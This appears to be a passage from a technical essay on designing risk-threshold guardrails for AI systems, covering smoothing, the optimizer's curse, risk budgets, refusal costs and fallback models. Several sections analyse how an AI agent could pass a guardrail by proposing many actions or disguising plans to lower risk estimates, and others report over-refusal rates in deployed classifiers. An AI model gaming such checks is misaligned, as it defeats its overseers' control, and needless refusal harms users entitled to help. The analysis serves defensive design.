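Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, describe smoothing as the most widely used method with a probabilistic guarantee, because it works with large models. Its main weakness is that low noise protects poorly against large changes to an image, while high noise makes the classifier less accurate. They use one smoothed model to choose the noise level for each image and another to classify it. The guarantee holds as long as the chosen level is the same for all nearby images. On a set of small images, this method certified 16% to 20% more images than earlier methods with adjustable noise at three of the sizes of change they tested, and it took about 60% more computation than standard smoothing.

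The main alternative is to build a network with a small Lipschitz constant, which gives a guarantee that holds with certainty and requires no sampling. A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so if no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, neither can the network. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled this approach to image models with one to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier systems had at most 32 million. However, they point out that there is no straightforward way to limit the Lipschitz constant of attention, which most language models rely on, so they replaced it with simple shifts of the data. A guardrail built on an ordinary language model therefore can't use their design directly.

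Smoothing doesn't depend on how the model works, so it can be applied to language models, but it takes a lot of computation. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that certification typically needs tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy copies of an input, and that the technique was designed for classifiers. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses only 200 copies per certificate for a language model that detects attacks in network traffic. In its tests, the smoothed detector resisted attacks more often than the certificates guaranteed, by up to 30 percentage points, partly because the test counted only cases that the detector had classified correctly before the attack.

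A computer can easily add noise to network traffic and images because they consist largely of numbers. For a written request, the guardrail would have to add noise to the numbers that represent the words inside the model, or randomly vary the wording. The guarantee would then cover only changes of that kind, and a user could change the request's meaning or style in other ways.

Smoothing can also hide a danger. Suppose a chemical recipe has a 5% risk of causing harm, but 99% of its altered copies are harmless because small changes to the ingredients usually ruin it. If the remaining 1% are as dangerous as the original, the smoothed estimate is 0.05%, and a guardrail with a cutoff of 0.1% allows the recipe.

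## Errors that are selected, accumulated or coordinated

Most of the rules so far treat an error as an accident that affects one decision. But an AI agent can search for actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates, small permitted risks can add up over a long task, and a single bias in the Predictor can change thousands of decisions at once.

### The optimizer's curse

If you choose the option with the best estimate, you should expect it to turn out worse than its estimate, even when the estimates are unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, explain that selection causes this disappointment, because an option is more likely to be chosen if its value has been overestimated. Suppose three options are all worth zero and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so the average disappointment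 is also 0.85. With 30 such options, the average disappointment is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

The optimizer's curse weakens only slowly as the options' true values move apart. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports that a simulation error made the original figures too low. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the corrected average disappointment is 0.54, up from 0.22, even though the best option is chosen 73% of the time.

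An agent that looks for actions the guardrail will pass is selecting for low risk estimates. Suppose the cutoff is 0.001, every action the agent considers has a true risk of 0.0015, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.0002. An action passes only if its estimate is at least 2.5 standard deviations too low, which has a probability of 0.6%. If the agent proposes 100 such actions, the lowest estimate is about 0.001 on average, and the chance that at least one passes is

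1 − (1 − 0.0062)^100 ≈ 46%.

The last column of the table gives the cutoff that would bring this chance back down to 0.6%.

| Actions proposed | Chance that at least one passes at 0.001 | Cutoff needed for 0.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.001 |
| 10 | 6% | 0.00085 |
| 100 | 46% | 0.00073 |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 0.00063 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 0.00053 |

The agent doesn't have to intend any harm for this to happen. It only has to keep proposing actions until one passes.

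The necessary cutoff falls slowly because large errors are very rare under a normal distribution. In practice, they may be more common. If a blind spot makes the Predictor rate one in 1,000 dangerous actions as almost riskless, an agent that tries 1,000 dangerous actions has a 63% chance of finding at least one that is misrated in this way, and lowering the cutoff to 0.0005 would not exclude it.

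A ramp also doesn't help when an agent searches for an action that will pass. With a band from 0.0008 to 0.0012, a single action with a true risk of 0.0015 passes about 1.5% of the time. If the agent proposes 100 such actions, at least one passes about 50% of the time when they all share one random threshold, and 77% of the time when each gets its own.

Smith and Winkler propose correcting each estimate with Bayes' rule before choosing. Suppose the true risks of such actions are normally distributed around 0.0015, with a standard deviation of 0.0002, the same as the error's. The corrected estimate is halfway between the raw estimate and 0.0015, so a raw estimate of 0.0009 becomes 0.0012, and the guardrail blocks the action. The correction doesn't depend on how many actions the agent proposes, because actions with a corrected estimate of 0.0012 have an average true risk of 0.0012.

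A perfect Predictor's estimates would already include this correction, because they would be posterior probabilities. The curse applies to any remaining errors, and to a prior that doesn't fit the actions the agent proposes. If the designers had set the prior's average at 0.0005, based on routine tasks, the guardrail would pass any action with a raw estimate below 0.0015. An action with a true risk of 0.0015 would then pass half the time.

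### Gaming a known cutoff

Besides searching, an agent can disguise an action to lower its estimated risk without lowering its true risk. Researchers call the general problem strategic classification. Their usual examples are people who open credit cards to improve their credit scores, or who retake admissions tests, without becoming more likely to repay a loan or do well at university.

Randomizing the decision can discourage this. In an example from *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020), half the applicants are qualified, acceptance is worth 1, and an unqualified applicant can cheat to look qualified at a cost of 0.5. If the rule accepts only those who look qualified, all the unqualified applicants cheat, and half the decisions are wrong. If the rule also accepts a random half of those who look unqualified, cheating raises an applicant's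 chance of acceptance by only 0.5, which doesn't exceed its cost. Nobody cheats, and 75% of the decisions are right.

Braverman and Garg prove a general version for decisions based on a single score. They measure a rule by its accuracy minus the effort qualified people spend changing their scores. Under simple assumptions about this effort, at least one of the best rules by this measure gives nobody a reason to cheat. Under such a rule, the chance of acceptance never rises faster than the effort needed to improve the score, which limits the rule's Lipschitz constant.

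Suppose an agent gains 1 unit from being permitted to act, and loses 0.3 units for each 0.0001 by which it lowers an action's risk estimate through disguise. Under a hard rule at 0.001, the agent benefits from disguising any action with an honest estimate between 0.001 and about 0.00133. With a ramp 0.0004 wide, lowering the estimate by 0.0001 raises the chance of permission by at most 25 percentage points. That is worth 0.25 units, less than the 0.3 units lost, so disguise leaves the agent worse off.

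This works only if disguising a plan is hard, and software may be able to reword a plan with almost no effort. If lowering the estimate by 0.0001 takes 0.01 units of effort, the chance of permission can fall by at most 1 percentage point for each 0.0001 increase in the estimate. A guardrail that blocks everything at 0.001 could then allow a completely harmless action at most 10% of the time.

Committing to a randomized rule is also difficult, because once nobody cheats, the decision maker would do better to go back to a hard rule. Braverman and Garg prove that any randomized rule more accurate than the best hard rule is unstable in this way. A university might switch back, but a guardrail can commit more easily because its scaffold is fixed code that others can audit. Braverman and Garg also find cases where making the score itself noisier improves accuracy, and suggest that institutions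 may find it easier to commit to noisy information than to a random decision.

Later work supports randomization with some qualifications. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, point out that the best randomized rule is never worse than the best hard rule, since it can put all its weight on that one rule. They prove that it is strictly better if even the best hard rules make mistakes and two of them are so different that no single response is a best way to game both. But hiding the random draw can hurt a decision maker who has to learn a good rule from repeated cases. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, explain that the learner's excess mistakes may keep growing in proportion to the number of cases if people respond without knowing which rule has been drawn, but can grow no faster than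 the square root of that number if people see the rule first.

Manipulation of eligibility scores can show up in their distribution. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, analysed about 18 million urban records from a Colombian census of poor households. Families with a poverty score of 47 or below qualified for subsidized health insurance. After local officials learned the scoring formula, around 1997, a sharp break appeared in the distribution at 47. In places where unusually many families gave almost identical answers in the same month, 97% of those families scored below 47. Most recorded scores matched the recorded answers, which suggests that people changed the answers rather than the final scores. Ordinary household surveys, where nothing depended on the result, showed no such break.

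Guardrail designers could run the same check on their logs. If far more actions have estimates between 0.0009 and 0.001 than between 0.001 and 0.0011, an agent has probably learned where the cutoff is.

### Small risks that add up

A series of permitted actions can be dangerous even if every risk estimate is correct. In the exploding-bandit paper, Bengio and colleagues calculate that 25 actions, each with a 10% risk of harm, will cause harm at least once with probability 1 − 0.9^25, or about 93%. With a cutoff of 0.001, about 700 independent actions at the limit bring the chance of harm to 50%.

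The total also depends on how the risks are related. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026), which studies AI agents that use tools, puts the risk of a whole task between the largest risk of any step and the sum of all the steps' risks. For 100 actions with a risk of 0.1% each, the total risk may be only 0.1% if all the actions depend on the same hidden fault. It is 9.5% if the risks are independent and 10% if no two harms can happen together.

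A cutoff based on costs and benefits can still make sense when small risks accumulate. Suppose a company allows 1,000 actions, each with a benefit of 1 and a 0.0009 probability of causing a harm of 1,000. There is a 59% chance of at least one harm, but the company still gains 100 units on average. Accumulation becomes a problem when one harm could ruin the company, or when someone has set a limit on the total risk.

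The 2026 safety case for the Predictor uses two limits: the guardrail's trigger for each answer, and a separate limit for the whole deployment. Bengio and colleagues define the deployment limit as the largest acceptable increase in the log-odds of harm compared with a system that always abstains. They acknowledge that many individually acceptable answers could add up to a larger effect. Even a Predictor that matched the posterior exactly might exceed the deployment limit, so their safety argument also has to assume that it wouldn't.

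Suppose the probability of harm is 0.0001 if the system always abstains, and both limits are set at a tenfold rise in the odds. An answer that adds 0.00005 to the probability raises the odds by only about 50%, so the guardrail releases it. After 100 such answers, the probability of harm is about 0.005 and the odds have risen about fiftyfold.

The trigger can even become more lenient as answers accumulate. It compares the probability of harm if the next answer is released with the probability if it is withheld, and any risk added by earlier answers raises both estimates. Once the probability without the next answer is 0.005, a tenfold rise in the odds would take it to nearly 0.05. The guardrail would therefore release an answer that added 0.04, although at the start it would have withheld one that added 0.001.

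### Sharing a risk budget

A risk budget limits total risk directly. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several harms occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the harms are related. Control engineers use this to divide a limit on total risk among a system's constraints. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) explains that the system meets the total limit if each constraint stays within its own risk limit and these limits add up to no more than the total. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) compares this to allocating a scarce resource, with the planner giving more risk to the steps that benefit most from it.

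Suppose a task has 100 steps and a total risk budget of 0.01. An equal split gives each step a limit of 0.0001. If five steps have a risk of 0.0009 and the other 95 have a risk of 0.00001, the equal split blocks the five, although the risks of all 100 steps add up to only 0.00545. A guardrail that subtracts each step's estimated risk from a shared budget can allow all 100 steps.

Researchers have recently proposed such budgets for AI agents. In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026), the system estimates the risk of each step from its rare, severe outcomes and compares that risk with the remaining budget. If the step would use up the budget exactly, the system allows it and then stops the task. If it would exceed the budget, the system returns to the previous safe state and tries a different action. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) borrows from insurance and gives each action a price, which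 has to fit within a reserve that shrinks as the agent acts. If an action doesn't fit, the system may replace it with a more limited one or refer it to a higher authority.

Trying a different action after each rejection brings back the optimizer's curse, because the agent continues until it finds one with a low enough risk estimate. The jump between allowing and blocking also remains. When 0.0009 of the budget is left, the guardrail allows a step estimated at 0.00089 and blocks one estimated at 0.00091, even though it would have allowed either earlier in the task.

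Errors in risk estimates add up along with the risks. If the estimates for 100 steps have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.0002, the errors partly cancel and their sum has a standard deviation of 0.002, a fifth of the budget. If every estimate is too low by 0.0001, the errors don't cancel and the total is too low by 0.01, the whole budget.

Designers must also decide when the budget resets. If each new conversation gets a full budget, an agent can spread a dangerous plan over many conversations. Bengio and colleagues mention resetting the budget for each episode, keeping a running total and changing the trigger over time, but leave these choices to future work. They also note that a designer must first establish how the risks of separate answers combine.

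*ToolChain-CRC* avoids adding up estimates by applying conformal risk control to complete tasks instead of single steps, so the held-out data already include any accumulated error. Actions within a task can depend on each other in any way, as long as whole tasks are exchangeable. An agent that learns a new way around the guardrail breaks that condition, and the designer would then have to collect new tasks.

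### One error across many decisions

A ramp limits how much a small error can change one decision, but it doesn't reduce the total number of decisions that a shared error changes when cases are evenly spread. Suppose there are N cases per unit of estimated risk, and every estimate falls by d. For any rule whose chance of permission falls steadily from 1 to 0, the expected number of changed decisions is

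N × d.

We can prove this by treating the rule as a hard rule with a random threshold T, which is possible for any rule of this kind. For a given T, the shift changes the decision for exactly those cases whose original estimates were between T and T + d. Because the cases are evenly spread, there are N × d of them wherever T is, so the average over all possible thresholds is also N × d.

In the earlier example of a million actions with risks spread evenly between 0 and 0.002, underestimating every risk by 0.0001 led a hard rule to permit 50,000 more actions. Under a ramp from 0.0008 to 0.0012, the same error raises the chance of permission by 25 percentage points for the 150,000 actions with risks between 0.0009 and 0.0012, and by an average of 12.5 points for the 50,000 actions just below that range and the 50,000 just above it. The expected number of extra permitted actions is therefore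 37,500 + 6,250 + 6,250 = 50,000, the same as under the hard rule. With a possible harm of 1,000, the error causes a loss of 2,500 units under either rule, in addition to what the ramp loses when there is no error.

The ramp does help when the cases cluster at the cutoff. If all million actions have a true risk of 0.00105, the same error changes every decision under the hard rule. Under the ramp, it raises the chance of permission from 37.5% to 62.5%, so it changes 250,000 decisions on average. If all the actions share one random threshold, though, the error has a 25% chance of changing every decision and otherwise changes none.

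Smoothing therefore helps against someone who can slightly shift the estimate for a chosen case or place many cases near the cutoff, but it does little about a Predictor that underestimates risk everywhere.

### Are dangerous Predictors rare?

Bengio and colleagues argue in the 2026 paper that training is very unlikely to produce a Predictor that causes a serious harm by underestimating risks. They call a Predictor dangerous if, even with its guardrail in place, it would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than the deployment limit. They argue that most serious harms would require a Predictor to misjudge many queries in a coordinated way.

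Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mental health chatbot that gradually harms its users. Suppose the harm requires the guardrail to approve 100 dangerous messages to each of 100 users, and that 1% of possible Predictors would make any given mistake. If the mistakes were independent, only a fraction 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000, of Predictors would make them all. This calculation is only an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence.

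The theorem groups Predictors by their loss, a measure of how far their answers are from the posterior. It uses two quantities:

- R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training starts.
- C is the most by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a group.

At every stage of training, the probability of having a dangerous Predictor is then at most

C × R.

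Within each group, training raises the dangerous share to at most C times its starting value, which was at most R. The overall probability is an average over the groups, so it can't exceed C × R. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the limit is one in a million.

Showing that C and R are small is difficult. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers in the world, and so gives no direct advantage to dangerous Predictors. But the theorem assumes that a finite C exists, and neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. Testers could show that R is large by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar losses, but failing to find them wouldn't prove that R is small. Bengio and colleagues have not yet shown that R is small in any specific scenario.

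A cluster of queries near the cutoff would weaken the argument considerably. Suppose the chatbot's 10,000 critical messages each have an independent posterior risk of 0.00105 of causing serious harm, and the guardrail blocks any message with an estimated risk of 0.001 or more. A perfect Predictor would block all of them. A Predictor that underestimates every risk by 0.0001 would approve all of them, and at least one serious harm would be almost certain. A single small bias, such as a tendency to round low probabilities down, could cause all 10,000 errors.

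The theorem would still be true, because its definition of a dangerous Predictor doesn't depend on why the errors occur. But R would have to count every Predictor with such a bias. If that were 1% of the Predictors in some group, the theorem could never show that the chance of a dangerous Predictor was below 1%. The paper's appendix allows for this kind of failure. It measures how many independent errors a harm requires, and includes a warning that dangerous Predictors may not be rare if the necessary errors hardly affect the loss. A shared error of 0.0001 probably wouldn't affect the loss much.

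A margin makes the bias less dangerous. If the guardrail blocks estimates of 0.0008 or more, a shared underestimate of 0.0001 no longer lets these messages through. But 10,000 messages with a posterior risk of 0.00075 would pass even with a perfect Predictor, and would have a more than 99.9% chance of causing at least one serious harm. In that case, the assumption about the deployment limit has failed.

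A risk budget handles both cases better than a margin. With a budget of 0.01, the guardrail would approve 13 messages with a risk of 0.00075 each and then stop. If it underestimated a risk of 0.00105 as 0.00095, it would approve 10 messages, with a total risk of 0.0105 instead of the intended 0.01. The total risk exceeds the budget roughly in proportion to the error, wherever the queries' risks lie. If the Predictor underestimated risks a hundredfold, the total risk could still be a hundred times the budget, so the budget protects only against small shared errors.

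## What each rule costs in lost usefulness

Every cautious rule blocks some actions that were worth taking. To compare the losses, suppose 1,000 actions have true risks spread evenly from 0 to 0.002. Each has a benefit of 1 unit and a possible harm of 1,000 units, so the cutoff is 0.001, and every risk estimate is exactly right. The hard rule allows the 500 actions below the cutoff, which have an average risk of 0.0005 and an average value of 0.5 units. Their total value is 250 units, the most any rule can get by allowing or blocking actions in this set.

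### One population, several rules

A margin of 0.0002 blocks the 100 actions with risks between 0.0008 and 0.001. These are a fifth of the actions the hard rule allows, but they would bring 100 units of benefit and 90 units of expected harm, so blocking them loses only 10 units, or 4% of the hard rule's net benefit. The table gives the same calculation for other rules. Its last column keeps the cutoff at 0.001 but assumes that harm, if it occurs, is a loss of only 100 units.

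| Rule | Actions allowed (average) | Expected harms | Value lost | Value lost if harm costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard rule at 0.001 | 500 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Ramp from 0.0008 to 0.0012 | 500 | 0.253 | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Margin of 0.0002 | 400 | 0.16 | 4% | 19% |
| ε-contamination, ε = 0.0002 | 400 | 0.16 | 4% | 19% |
| Ramp from 0.0006 to 0.001 | 400 | 0.163 | 5.3% | 19% |
| Margin of 0.0004 | 300 | 0.09 | 16% | 39% |
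| ε-contamination, ε = 0.0005 | 250 | 0.063 | 25% | 49% |
| Hysteresis, 0.0008 and 0.0004, new tasks blocked | 200 | 0.04 | 36% | 59% |

When the cutoff equals b/c, the fraction of value lost to a safety margin is the square of the fraction by which the margin lowers the cutoff. Lowering the cutoff by a fifth loses 4% of the value, and lowering it by half loses 25%. Dividing it by ten lowers it by nine tenths, which loses 81%.

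The ramp that ends at the cutoff blocks 100 actions on average, just like the margin of 0.0002, but it loses about 13 units instead of 10. The margin blocks the 100 riskiest actions below the cutoff, which are worth the least. Because the ramp is smooth, it sometimes blocks an action with a risk of 0.0007 and allows a less valuable one with a risk of 0.0009, which accounts for the extra 3 units.

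Hysteresis does badly here because a new task's risk has to be below the lower threshold, and its slow releases add losses that the table doesn't include. The plausible-set bound isn't in the table because it depends on rival theories as well as on the risk. In the bandit experiment, the bound blocked almost everything when α was close to zero.

A margin is at a disadvantage when estimates are exact, but it can help when they are too low. If every estimate is too low by 0.0002, the hard rule loses 10 units and a margin of 0.0002 loses none. If every estimate is too high by 0.0002, the hard rule still loses 10 units, but the margin loses 40. If the two errors are equally likely, the average loss is 10 units for the hard rule and 20 for the margin. For evenly spread risks like these, the best margin equals the average underestimate, which is zero if the errors are unbiased. Designers who expect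 unbiased errors therefore need another reason for a margin, such as a legal limit.

### When the cutoff is already strict

If each harm causes a loss of only 100 units, the cutoff should be 0.01, and allowing all 1,000 actions would be worth 900 units. If a regulator instead sets the cutoff at 0.001, the hard rule yields 475 units. Adding a margin of 0.0002 blocks another 100 actions, worth about 0.91 units each, which reduces the total by 91 units, or 19%.

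If each harm counts as a loss of 10,000 units, the same cutoff is too loose. The hard rule does 2,000 units worse in total than blocking everything, and adding the margin reduces that shortfall by 800 units.

Caution therefore loses little value when the cutoff reflects the harm from each kind of error, but much more when the cutoff is already stricter than that. This matters in organizations where several people each add caution. Suppose the right cutoff is 0.001, a policy team halves it, and an engineer then subtracts a margin of 0.0002 for estimation error. The engineer's margin would have lost 10 units at the original cutoff, but it loses 60 after the policy team's change. Together, the two changes lose 49% of the value. It would be better to agree on one margin and write down what it covers.

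### Refusals in deployed AI systems

Most real requests are far from any cutoff. If 950 of the 1,000 actions had no risk and the other 50 had risks spread evenly from 0 to 0.002, a margin of 0.0002 would block about five actions and lose 0.05% of the value. But all five might come from chemists. In published figures for AI systems, wrong refusals are similarly rare overall but common in a few fields.

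*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a guardrail for Anthropic's Claude models in which separate AI models screen requests and answers for dangerous content. The classifiers raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When they flag a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* gives the average rate across all sessions, and *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects results from independent testers.

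| System | Cases | Refused or passed on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 classifiers | Chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam | 1.5% | *Constitutional Classifiers* |
| 2025 classifiers | Chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level test | 26% | *Constitutional Classifiers* |
| Fable 5 | All sessions | under 5% | Anthropic |
| Fable 5 | Tasks in Artificial Analysis's general index | about 8% | *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* |
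| Fable 5 | Long tasks in Agents' Last Exam | about 35% | *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* |
| Fable 5 | Biology and cybersecurity questions tested by Vals AI | nearly 100% | *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* |

The high rates were deliberate. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Later in June, it added a classifier to block a particular method of bypassing the safeguards, and accepted that this would flag more harmless coding and debugging requests.

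Fable 5 initially blocked almost all biology requests, including questions about symptoms and laboratory results. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay the model's general release by weeks or months. A wide margin that causes wrong refusals is easier to defend as a temporary measure when the alternative is that nobody can use the model. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

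Better classifiers can reduce wrong refusals without letting more dangerous requests through. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that larger classifiers generally flagged fewer harmless chemistry questions at the same level of protection. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested language models on screening biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% and 7%. The difference for toxins could be chance, but the difference for harmless sequences is much too large to be. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of the toxins or harmless sequences, so a designer who looked only at wrong refusals would have picked it.

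The main model's refusals seem to reduce usefulness much less than the classifiers around it do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026, September version) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that, without the production classifiers, the model refused none of the harmless requests on sensitive topics when developers' software called it directly, and 0.34% of them in the consumer app. With its classifiers, Fable 5.1 blocked much less defensive coding work than Fable 5, but more than the less capable Claude Opus 5.

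These refusal rates don't measure how much value is lost. The same 100 blocked actions lost 10 units of value in one of the cases above and 91 in the other. A 5% refusal rate could therefore mean a small loss or a serious one, depending on what users would have done with the answers.

### Who pays for a wrong refusal

Besides withholding an answer, a wrong refusal can also cost money. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that switching models in the middle of a conversation normally means paying 1.25 to 2 times the base price to process the conversation again. Anthropic reduced this to a tenth of the base price when a classifier forces the switch. It also waived the input charge for requests blocked before any output.

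Later turns in the conversation can also go straight to the weaker model. One false alarm can then affect every answer that follows, as it can under hysteresis with a very low release threshold.

Anthropic has since withdrawn part of the waiver. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company now charges for some requests blocked before any output, to disrupt coordinated attacks. The charge applies to biology and to attempts to copy or develop advanced AI models, the categories where its false-positive rates were lowest as of September 2026. The charge makes searching for a request that passes more expensive, which a margin or a ramp can't do. But users whose requests are wrongly blocked in these categories also pay it.

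### Referring borderline cases

A guardrail can allow a case, block it, or refer it to a person, a slower check or a weaker model. C. K. Chow published the standard rule for such referrals in 1970. A case should be referred when the expected loss from the best immediate decision is greater than the loss from referring. With two possible answers, a loss of 1 for a mistake and a loss of 0.1 for a referral, the guardrail should decide only when the more likely answer has at least a 90% chance of being right. If the loss from a referral is 0.5 or more, referring never lowers the expected loss, because the more likely of two answers is right at least half the time.

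For the guardrail, the two mistakes have different costs. Allowing an action that causes harm loses 999 units compared with blocking it, and blocking a harmless action loses 1. Suppose a reviewer can find out for certain whether an action would cause harm. By Chow's rule, referral pays when its cost is less than both

999p and 1 − p.

If a review subtracts 0.1 units of value, a reviewer this good should see every case with a risk from about 0.0001 to 0.9, which is far more than the borderline cases.

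A reviewer who can only produce a better estimate of the risk is worth much less. Suppose an action's risk is equally likely to be 0.0008 or 0.0012. Learning the true risk gains 0.2 units if it is 0.0008, because the guardrail can then allow the action, and nothing if it is 0.0012. The average gain is 0.1 units, so a review that uses up 0.1 units only breaks even. Before hiring reviewers, designers should therefore ask whether the reviewers will have information that the guardrail lacks.

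Most checks are somewhere in between. Suppose a software patch has a 0.001 risk of a harmful fault, and a further test catches 90% of faulty patches and wrongly fails 5% of sound ones, independently of earlier tests. The patch passes about 94.9% of the time, and the chance that it is faulty and still passes is 0.0001. Deploying the patch only if it passes is worth 0.949 units, minus 0.1 for expected harm and 0.1 for the test, or about 0.75 units. At this risk, deploying immediately and blocking the patch are both worth nothing.

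The test is worth using for risks between about 0.00017 and 0.0084. At either end of this range, testing is exactly as good as the alternative, so a small error in the risk estimate loses almost nothing. In this respect referral is better than a margin, which moves the switch between actions to a risk level where a small error loses more.

### Limited capacity

In the population of 1,000 actions, this rule would send 917 for testing and raise the total value from 250 units to about 755. If only 100 tests are available, they are best used on actions with risks between about 0.00098 and 0.00118, which raises the total to about 324. About 90 of these actions are above the cutoff. The gain from a test is largest at the cutoff and falls about nine times as fast below it as above it, because an action below the cutoff already has some value without a test.

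The designer can get the same result by treating each test as if it reduced usefulness by 0.83 units instead of 0.1. The limit also brings back the jump for individual cases, because an action just outside this range misses a gain of about 0.73 units. The total hardly changes, because another action takes its place.

Even a low referral rate can require many human reviewers. If a service gets a million requests a day and refers 5% of them, reviewers have 50,000 cases to decide each day. One plant operator is supposed to handle at most 300 alarms a day. If each reviewer decides that many cases, the service needs about 167 reviewers. If it hires fewer, cases either wait or reviewers approve them in a hurry.

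Automatic checks can handle most of this work. Anthropic describes a two-stage check for cybersecurity in Fable 5.1. A simple probe monitors the model's internal activity on every request, and only the requests it flags go to a separate language model. If the probe adds 1% to the computation for every request, and the second check adds 24% for the 5% of requests that are flagged, the average increase is 2.2%. The probe then needs its own safety margin, because any dangerous request it misses never reaches the second check.

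Another possibility is to check each user once instead of every request. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes how organizations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions. One review can then cover thousands of requests, so a single wrong approval can let an organization get thousands of answers it shouldn't have.

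### Passing the request to a weaker model

A weaker model has no queue. Suppose its answer has 70% of the benefit of the stronger model's answer and a tenth of the risk. The three options are then worth:

- 1 − 1,000p for the stronger model
- 0.7 − 100p for the weaker model
- 0 for a refusal.

The stronger model is best for risks below about 0.00033, the weaker model is best from there to 0.007, and refusal is best above that. Without the weaker model, the stronger one should answer everything below 0.001. A good fallback therefore justifies a much stricter threshold for the stronger model, and a wide margin loses less usefulness than one would expect from its refusal rate. In the population of 1,000 actions, using both models is worth 625 units, compared with 250 for the hard rule.

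Test results for Fable 5 show how much usefulness a fallback model can recover. On the hardest set of GPQA questions, *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives Fable 5's score as 55.6% if refusals count as failures and 93.2% if Opus 4.8 answers the refused questions. On Vals AI's overall index, where refusals were rarer, the fallback raised the score only from 74.9% to 75.1%. The fallback seems to help less with long tasks. In Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 did alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over, although the second group may have been harder.

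The calculation depends on the weaker model being less dangerous. If its answers carry half the risk instead of a tenth, using it is best only for risks between 0.0006 and 0.0014. Designers will have to check this again as weaker models improve.

### When refusing is dangerous

The examples so far have given refusing a value of zero, but for some requests its value is far below that. Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks how to treat a rare poisoning. There is a 0.002 chance that the answer helps someone cause a death, and a 0.005 chance that the patient dies for lack of the answer. A guardrail that compares only the first number with a cutoff of 0.001 refuses. If a death counts as −1,000 units and the answer has a further benefit of 1, answering is worth −1 and refusing is worth −5, so refusing is 4 units worse than answering.

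If p₁ is the probability of harm from answering and p₀ the probability of harm from refusing, answering is better when

p₁ − p₀ < b / c.

The cutoff is the same as before, but it now applies to the difference between the two options, so the guardrail needs an estimate for both. In the example, the difference is −0.003, well below 0.001.

The Scientist AI guardrail does estimate both, so it would release an answer that made the specified harm less likely. But Bengio and colleagues leave out cases where abstaining carries risk, and their rule might not work there for several reasons. The first is that the designers choose the harmful event. If they define it as a poisoning that the system helped to cause, the patient's death doesn't count against refusing. They could define it as any death, but a single yes-or-no event can't give different harms different weights.

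Suppose a company asks for help in stopping a cyberattack. There is a 0.002 chance that the request comes from an attacker who would do 1,000 units of damage, and refusing raises the chance of a 100-unit data loss by 0.05. Refusing therefore adds 5 units of expected harm, compared with 2 for answering. The guardrail can only determine that answering is less harmful if it multiplies each probability by the corresponding harm before comparing them.

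A margin can also block answers that reduce harm. If each estimate can be off by 0.001, the difference can be off by 0.002, so a guardrail that blocks whenever the true difference might exceed 0.001 has to start blocking at an estimated difference of −0.001. It would then refuse an answer that lowers the probability of harm by 0.0005, even though that answer is worth 1.5 units more than a refusal because it is useful and also prevents harm. When both options are dangerous, the designers have to choose the margin by comparing the consequences of wrongly blocking an answer with those of wrongly allowing one.

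For AI agents, Bengio and colleagues say that the guardrail needs a conservative default action or policy for when a proposed action looks too risky. Doing nothing is often a bad default. If a database migration is half finished, restoring the last backup might be better, but the guardrail would also have to estimate the risks of doing that.

Designers should also estimate the risks of referring a question to a human reviewer or a weaker model. If the reviewer doesn't approve an answer until tomorrow, the pharmacist may be no better off than after a refusal, and a weaker model may give the wrong dose. The risks of refusal and referral will probably be harder to estimate than the risks of answering. If an answer contributes to a disaster, investigators may find it in the system's records, but there is usually little evidence of what happened to someone after a refusal.
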